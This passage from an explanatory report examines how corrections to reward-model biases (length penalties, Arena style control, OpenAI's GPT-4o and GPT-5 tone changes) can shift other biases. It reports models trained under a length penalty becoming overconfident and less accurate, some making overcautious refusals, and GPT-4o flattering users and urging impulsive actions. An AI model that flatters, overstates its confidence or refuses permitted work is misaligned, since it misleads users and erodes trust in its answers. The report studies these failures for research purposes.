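None of these four self-training studies measured self-preference. They tracked win rates, length, accuracy, or agreement with humans and other judges, and a change in self-preference could go unnoticed in any of these measures. Measuring it would require having every version of the model compare its latest answers with equally good ones from a fixed group of outside models, and checking the verdicts against a standard that does not change between rounds. The methods of Chen, Wang and colleagues or Yang and colleagues could supply that standard.

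The nearest evidence is *Pride and Prejudice* by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), which Chen, Wang and colleagues cite. It reports that language models amplify their self-bias during self-refinement, when a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Self-refinement changes only the text, while self-rewarding training also changes the judge.

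## A length penalty that raised overconfidence

A correction can reduce the bias it targets while training strengthens another that nobody is measuring. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They demonstrated it by penalising length during training and then testing the models for other faults.

### Twelve training runs

The experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens. A fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted λ points from the score per 100 tokens. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each.

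They then measured answer length on new instructions. To test confidence, they asked the model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had it give each answer with the probability that it was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
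| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The runs with λ = 0 show that the penalty caused the damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make models overconfident, so without these runs it could have explained the results. But they used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps, and confidence, calibration and accuracy barely changed. Those measures changed only when the researchers added the penalty, and at λ = 8 every change except the one in MMLU was statistically significant.

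Most of the extra overconfidence came from a drop in accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Higher stated confidence accounts for 4 of those 19 extra points, and lower accuracy accounts for the other 15. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

The stronger penalty also overcorrected the bias. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to reverse that. With λ = 8, answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The side effects at λ = 4 were at or near the edge of statistical significance, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. The harm is therefore clear only with a penalty about twice as strong as this model needed.

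### How one correction moves another feature

The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Reward models already prefer confident answers, so nothing in the score offsets this effect.

The numbers in this example are invented. Among the starting model's answers, length and confidence each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 points per unit of confidence, and β is 1. For bell curves, the formula for the best policy shifts the features' averages by the covariance matrix times the vector of reward weights, divided by β. Here, each feature's average moves by its own reward weight minus half of the other's.

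| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Length weight removed | 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

Before the correction, the reward model's preference for confidence raises confidence by 0.5, and the extra hedging in longer answers lowers it by 0.5, so the two effects cancel out. Removing the length weight removes the second effect, so confidence rises even though the weight on confidence never changed. Length also ends up below its starting point, because confident answers tend to be short.

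Rescaling the scores would make the rise larger. Removing the length weight reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.87 to 0.5. If training rescales the scores to their original spread, the weight on confidence grows by the same factor and confidence rises by 0.87. GRPO could produce this effect because it rescales the scores within each group of answers.

Lamparth and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. That would require checking whether, among the trained policy's own answers of a given length, the reward model's scores depended on confidence. They also did not measure whether the penalised models refused more questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone graded all the TriviaQA answers, so its mistakes would affect accuracy, calibration error and AUROC together.

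The length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. When the researchers asked "are you sure?" after each answer, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its correct answers at the three penalty strengths, with no significant trend. Yet length and sycophancy were related in a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correlation in existing answers suggests how a correction might change the model, but the effect in training can differ in size and even direction.

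According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed length penalty to three other models and found that quality still declined late in training, this time with overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare their frequency with that in an unpenalised model.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

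| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution because confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell. That label depends on treating TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality. If they used MMLU accuracy instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. A developer who values short answers for their own sake might accept a small loss of accuracy to get them, but probably not a loss of 15 points.

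Substitution covers any movement in another spurious feature, so a length penalty that also made the model less sycophantic would still be a "contaminated" success. Overcorrection has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, covering only losses of quality that come without a shift in another bias.

A correction can lower quality because it is too strong or because it removes something useful. Applying fractions of the correction can distinguish the two. If some fraction gives better quality than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information, and a milder correction will only reduce the loss in quality. In the GRPO experiment, neither λ = 4 nor λ = 8 improved TriviaQA accuracy, but two penalties are too few for a proper test.

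The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to fit the correction. In one calculated example, the reward for length follows a curve, so its estimated slope depends on how long the audit answers are. With audit answers of average length, the estimated weight on length was 1, and removing it led to harmful substitution. The same reward model and starting policy with much shorter audit answers gave an estimate of −1.4, and the correction became a contaminated success.

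### What audit data can't show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot in general distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the tests include the true quality of every audit answer.

The proof constructs four cases that have identical audit data but different outcomes after training. The best policy depends on both the reward and the starting policy. The audit data contain the reward's scores but need not contain any information about the starting policy, so changing the starting policy can change the outcome without changing any audit score.

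The table adapts the construction to length and confidence. The reward gives one point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, but true quality depends only on accuracy. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, and β is 1. The correction removes the points for length, which lowers average length by one unit in every case.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
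|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Both correlations describe answers from the starting policy. (In the original proof, length has a positive correlation with the second spurious feature, so that feature falls instead of rising. The definition counts this as substitution too.)

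The theorem shows that such cases exist, which rules out a guarantee based on audit data alone, but it does not show how common they are. Audit scores still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) of ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under PPO.

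The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the overseer knows β, the overseer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This works poorly when training favours rare answers. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, however much training later increases its frequency.

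A second theorem shows that the overseer can always identify the correct outcome if it measures true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature on the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. Scores and features must have finite limits, no feature can duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The last condition can fail in practice. For example, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The overseer also needs a good measure of true quality, which it often lacks. Because the test compares averages, it would miss a model that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount.

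Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend trying two starting policies from different families and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. A change in spread alters the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it cannot be detected from ranking accuracy.

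### Testing published corrections again

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the length correction mentioned in earlier sections. The correction needs no new labels or training. For each answer, it estimates the average score of answers with similar lengths and subtracts that average from the answer's score. If 500-character answers average 2 points and 1,500-character answers average 3, a 1,500-character answer that scores 1.4 points higher than a 500-character one leads by only 0.4 after the correction.

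To estimate the averages, the method fits a line to the scores of answers with nearby lengths, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. It assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If longer answers are better, the method subtracts some of the score they earned for quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore add a setting that subtracts only part of the estimate.

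The correction did well in their own tests. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3 points on average. They also chose pairs for DPO using corrected scores, uncorrected scores, and scores with a fixed length penalty, and compared the results. The table gives the results for one of the two reward models used in that comparison.

| Model | Scores used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
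|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Uncorrected | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Corrected | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Uncorrected | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Corrected | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

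Both length corrections raised the win rate and recovered part of the benchmark accuracy lost under ordinary DPO. These results come from trained policies, so they are good evidence that correcting length can help. But Huang and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, and an average over eight benchmarks could hide a decline on one of them.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this score correction and the hidden-state correction by Fein and colleagues on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers that a small Llama model had written to the same prompt, so only the correlation between score and length within a prompt could affect the choice. On the open-ended prompts, the score correction nearly eliminated the average correlation across all answers, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

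The next table shows how the choices changed. The length-adjusted win rates compare answers chosen with a correction against those chosen without it, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Win rate, score correction | Win rate, hidden-state correction | GSM8K accuracy: none / score / hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% / 32.3% / 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% / 67.9% / 71.3% |
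| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% / 68.3% / 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% / 71.3% / 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% / 66.2% / 65.7% |

The score correction significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. The hidden-state correction helped four and harmed one. Both corrections made the AllenAI model's choices worse on open-ended prompts, and the score correction also lowered its mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

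Most of these differences are small, and the length-controlled win rate is an imperfect measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. The re-tests also did not track confidence or other biases, and they used only one setting of the score correction, which its inventors suggest adjusting. The failures could therefore be either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

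### Thirty methods, none certified

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training. They found direct evidence that five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the quality of answers from trained policies or of answers selected by the reward model, but their papers did not report changes across a stated list of other biases. The papers on the remaining thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on quality in this way.

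Some of the five methods that failed worked elsewhere. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in preference data, and the resulting policy lost to ordinary PPO on dialogue but beat it on technical questions. The evidence that Park and colleagues' DPO penalty failed comes from summaries at one value of β, where the win rate against reference summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the decline as not significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

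A re-test by Bu and colleagues (2025) shows a more obvious overshoot. After training on length-balanced data, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. When a judge compared them with the uncorrected policy's answers, they won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method, which lets the reward for length vary with the prompt, won 37% and lost 28%.

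None of the surveyed studies measured stated confidence on the trained policy's answers, even though a length penalty could plausibly affect it. The survey therefore mainly shows a lack of evidence, and a method whose effect on confidence was not measured may still be harmless. Leng and colleagues did measure stated confidence, but the survey does not include their corrections, which target confidence itself.

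### Does the result reach other models?

The training experiment covers one policy and one reward model, both from the Llama family, and one set of prompts. Training lasted 600 steps, and the 256-token limit kept answers from getting very long. A larger model might know more of the answers, or express uncertainty in fewer words, and so lose less under the same penalty.

Studies of reasoning models support part of the result. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that a larger length penalty shortens answers faster but lowers accuracy faster, and that accuracy falls more for each token saved. Early in training, shorter answers are more often correct than longer ones. That advantage shrinks as training continues, so the same penalty becomes less useful.

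Shortening does not always reduce accuracy, though. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained three models with several kinds of length control and tested them in two domains. The accuracy of individual answers rose and then fell as average length increased. With longer outputs, the model's most common answer was more often correct, but its individual answers varied more around it. A length penalty can therefore improve the accuracy of a model that writes too much, but reduce it if the model is already near the best length.

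These results are about accuracy, not confidence. They also suggest another possible explanation for the decline in the Llama experiment, that the penalty removed useful reasoning. TriviaQA questions need only a short answer and a probability, so there was less reasoning to remove than in mathematics. Still, the experiment cannot distinguish a general loss of accuracy on open questions from a loss caused by the model learning to sound confident.

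### Passing a bias to the next round

No one in this experiment revised the penalty and trained again. Lamparth and colleagues warn that when correction is repeated, each round may shift a bias that the next round then has to correct. An overseer who found the 43-point confidence gap at λ = 8 might next discount the model's stated confidence. Even if that brought average confidence down to match accuracy, it would not restore the lost accuracy. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence figure would also leave AUROC at 0.65, because the answers would still rank in the same order by confidence.

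The two-feature illustration shows how a bias could pass back and forth between the features. Each round starts from the original policy. The overseer picks the feature that is now too high and changes its penalty until its average returns to its starting value, leaving the other penalty unchanged.

| Round | Feature corrected | Excess length | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.75 | 0 |
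| 1 | Length | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Confidence | 0.188 | 0 |
| 3 | Length | 0 | 0.094 |
| 4 | Confidence | 0.047 | 0 |

Each round corrects one feature and creates a smaller excess in the other. The excess halves each time because the correlation is −0.5. With a correlation of −0.9, it would shrink by only a tenth per round, and removing 90% of it would take about 22 rounds. Repeated correction can therefore end bias substitution, but it may take many rounds. An overseer who measured only length would stop after the first round and leave confidence 0.375 too high.

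Correcting several features at once can be worse. For example, three features that each have a variance of 1 and a reward weight of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, all start 2.2 units too high. If three overseers each subtract the full excess they measure, the features move to −2.64 and then to 3.17, and the swings keep growing. If the overseers corrected one feature at a time, the features would settle, because each overseer would see the previous correction's effect before acting. Overseers who know the correlations could also calculate all three corrections together.

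In real training, a new reward model can also change the weights, and a new policy can change the correlations, so the bias may have changed for reasons other than the latest correction. To isolate that correction's effect, the overseer would have to train a second policy without it in the same round, because comparing the new policy only with the previous round's would include the effects of everything else that changed.

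## Corrections after release: style-adjusted rankings and ChatGPT's tone

People keep correcting for a model's biases after its release. Public rankings adjust for style, developers watch those rankings when they build the next model, and companies change a chatbot's tone when users complain. Each round takes months, and the models, the users and the companies' aims can all change in that time, so it is hard to tell what any one correction did.

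Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, is a widely followed ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes to give each model a single score. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced style control. This adjustment, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect from the scores.

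### Estimating strength and style together

With one style feature, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + wz),

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in style between their answers, and the coefficient w measures how much that difference sways voters. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled so that LMSYS can compare length with other features. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520. The regression finds the strengths and the coefficient that make the recorded votes most probable. The adjusted ranking then uses only the strengths.

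Suppose A and B meet 2,000 times. In half the battles their answers are equally long, and A wins 48%. In the other half A's answer is longer by two units of z, and A wins 60%. A's log-odds of winning are −0.08 in the first half and 0.41 in the second, so two units of length add 0.49 and w is about 0.24. A wins 54% of all the battles, so an ordinary ranking puts it first. But its strength at equal length is 0.08 below B's. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, correcting for length moves A from 28 points ahead of B to 14 behind.

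The example works only because the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, it would be impossible to tell from these votes whether A won because it was stronger or because its answers were longer, and the regression would have to estimate w from other models' battles.

Dubois and colleagues had already used this approach in length-controlled AlpacaEval, with a language model as the judge. Their version divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies the tanh function so that the adjustment levels off when the difference is very large. Because it uses the absolute rather than relative difference, it treats a pair of responses with 20 and 40 tokens the same as a pair with 500 and 520.

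### The models that moved

Style control changed the August 2024 ranking considerably. The table gives the places of five models.

| Model | Votes alone | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

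Arena's voters aren't alone in preferring long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking based on people using Scale's chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of comparisons there, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

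By April 2025 many new models on Arena sounded more emotional than their predecessors. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify the tone.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
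| Emoji | – | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 |

With all these adjustments, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, but that figure also reflects the answers' length, formatting and the models that wrote them. The coefficients, which control for these factors, suggest that tone had a much smaller effect than length.

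### What a change in the coefficient can mean

The length coefficient fell by 0.011 between the two dates, but the 2025 regression added emoji and tone, which could account for the whole difference. In August 2024, adding formatting to the regression lowered the length coefficient from 0.267 to 0.249, a larger drop, with no change in the votes. The later drop therefore doesn't show that voters had tired of long answers or that developers had responded to style control.

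The length coefficient also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose it is 0.1 for programming questions and 0.3 for everything else. If programming grows from a tenth of all prompts to a quarter, the overall coefficient falls from about 0.28 to 0.25, even though the voters and models haven't changed. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published by Arena under its earlier name, LMArena, reports a substantial increase in programming and other hard prompts in 2025 and describes the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time.

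New models can also change the coefficient. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If more models reason this way, the regression will attribute some of their quality to length. A similar confound probably explains why users in Scale AI's regression appeared to prefer answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so loading time may have been a proxy for something else, such as a more thorough answer.

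In a blog post on about 98,000 of Arena's 2025 votes, Liu (2026) found that the coefficient for word count dropped 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14, when the two models had similar overall win rates. Liu's regression did not include the models' strengths, so word count partly reflected the quality of strong models that also wrote more. Arena's regression includes strength and should suffer less from this problem. But it gives each model one strength for all prompts, so it cannot account for a model that writes more on the questions it answers best.

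Developers could also adapt without changing the coefficient. The overseer in the surplus-token loop measured how much padding was left, but Arena's coefficient measures how many votes a given difference in length wins. If every developer halved the length of its answers, every z would stay the same, and the coefficient might too.

A randomised test would avoid most of these problems. Arena could show voters the same answer at two lengths and repeat the test a year later with the same prompts and answers. Any change in the results would then come from the voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

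### Developers who optimise for votes

The evidence that developers respond to the ranking is stronger than the evidence that they respond to its corrections. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles and found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

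Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. When the versions do differ, choosing the highest scorer works like best-of-n selection with voters as the reward model, so it favours whatever voters like, including style.

Companies can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. In a controlled experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as overfitting to Arena, though part of the improvement could be real skill at answering the kinds of questions people ask there. Some of the researchers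 had submitted models to the ranking for Cohere, a competing developer.

The clearest case is the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It was also one of the models that fell in the rankings when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for tone. Enthusiasm won votes with or without style control, and nothing in the statement suggests that Meta was reacting to style control. Still, this could be bias substitution, if Meta turned to enthusiasm because style control had made length and formatting less valuable. Other developers were changing their models in the same months, and each change altered the competition for the rest, as happens when several learners react to one another.

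Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on raw votes will still teach its model to write at length unless it makes its own correction. Developers may also still test several unreleased versions privately and receive conversation data from the tests, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

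### Arena's corrections in 2026

Style control now appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the company noticed that style had different effects in its search ranking and switched that ranking's default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, contains no style coefficients to compare with the earlier 0.2381.

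In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The votes from these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model in the earlier turns of the conversation. In May, Arena added two corrections, a regression term for each bias. Both biases appeared in votes collected by a new method, so an overseer can create a need for correction without any change in the models.

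Style control adjusts for an answer's polish, which partly addresses the worry that polish will hide errors. In 2026, Arena also introduced an optional factuality ranking that measures errors directly. Automated search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in a sample of battles is true, and the ranking gives these results a weight of 25% alongside the votes. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased.

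Like scoring stated confidence against correctness, this depends less on how models write, so a change of style is less likely to make it out of date. But the factuality part never penalises a model for making no claims, just as the Brier score alone rewards a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Arena relies on voters to mark down empty answers.

### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

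A preference that barely affects a ranking can still have a large effect in training. Liu's measure of flattery did not predict which answers won on Arena, and the coefficients for tone were small. But the raters in Singhal and colleagues' data also preferred longer answers only slightly, yet training more than doubled answer length.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

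OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 3. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.2 points. At 30%, it raises the score by 0.2 points. The incentive changes direction at 25%, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish its weights or tests of each change separately, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

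The company's checks before release missed the problem. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt when they read an answer, which may be before they acted on its advice. More ratings of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

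### A colder GPT-5, then a warmer one

OpenAI promised to use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities, because one default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced that it would retire its earlier models. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that many users found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. Just over a day after announcing the retirement, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back. Later that month it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question".

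OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but the posts Tangermann quotes give no figures. The comparison covers only two versions of GPT-5, so it cannot show whether either was more or less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

### Overshoot, or users who disagree

ChatGPT became too agreeable in April, too cold in early August and warmer again within weeks, possibly because OpenAI overcorrected. Suppose users want a warmth of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the April update was at 8. OpenAI aims for 5, but the model responds more strongly than expected, and GPT-5 comes out at 2. Smaller steps or better measurements would fix this.

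The same swings can occur without any overshoot if users want different things. Suppose half of them want a warmth of 2 and the other half want 8. With the default at 7, the first group complains, so the company moves it to 3. Then the second group complains, and the company moves it back. The company hits its target exactly each time. Smaller steps might settle the default at 5, but everyone would still be 3 points from what they want, so offering a choice of personalities would help more.

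The evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better. Tangermann describes users arguing with one another about how GPT-5 should behave. The complaints were also about different qualities, endorsing bad ideas in April and seeming too formal in August. A model can be friendly and still disagree with the user. If OpenAI's internal tests were right, the August change added warmth without undoing the correction for sycophancy. But the company had an interest in saying so and, as Tangermann points out, did not explain how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy.

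OpenAI's aims may also have shifted. In the spring it decided to rely less on short-term feedback, but in August it reversed a decision about a day after announcing it because of users' first reactions. GPT-5 was also a new model and differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so its coldness may have had little to do with the earlier correction.

To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to run one fixed set of tests on the April update, the restored GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5. The tests would need to score warmth separately from sycophancy, which could be measured by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Overshoot would mean that GPT-5 came out colder than OpenAI intended, so the company would also have to record its target before each release. Running the same tests on later versions would show whether the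 swings were getting smaller.

OpenAI could also assign personalities to users at random and ask the same users for their opinions after a day and again after a month. If most preferred something in the middle, overshoot would be a more likely explanation. Two groups with steady but opposite preferences would suggest that users disagree, and opinions that changed over the month would show that first reactions are a poor guide. Training a version of GPT-5 without the measures against sycophancy would show whether those measures had made GPT-5 cold.
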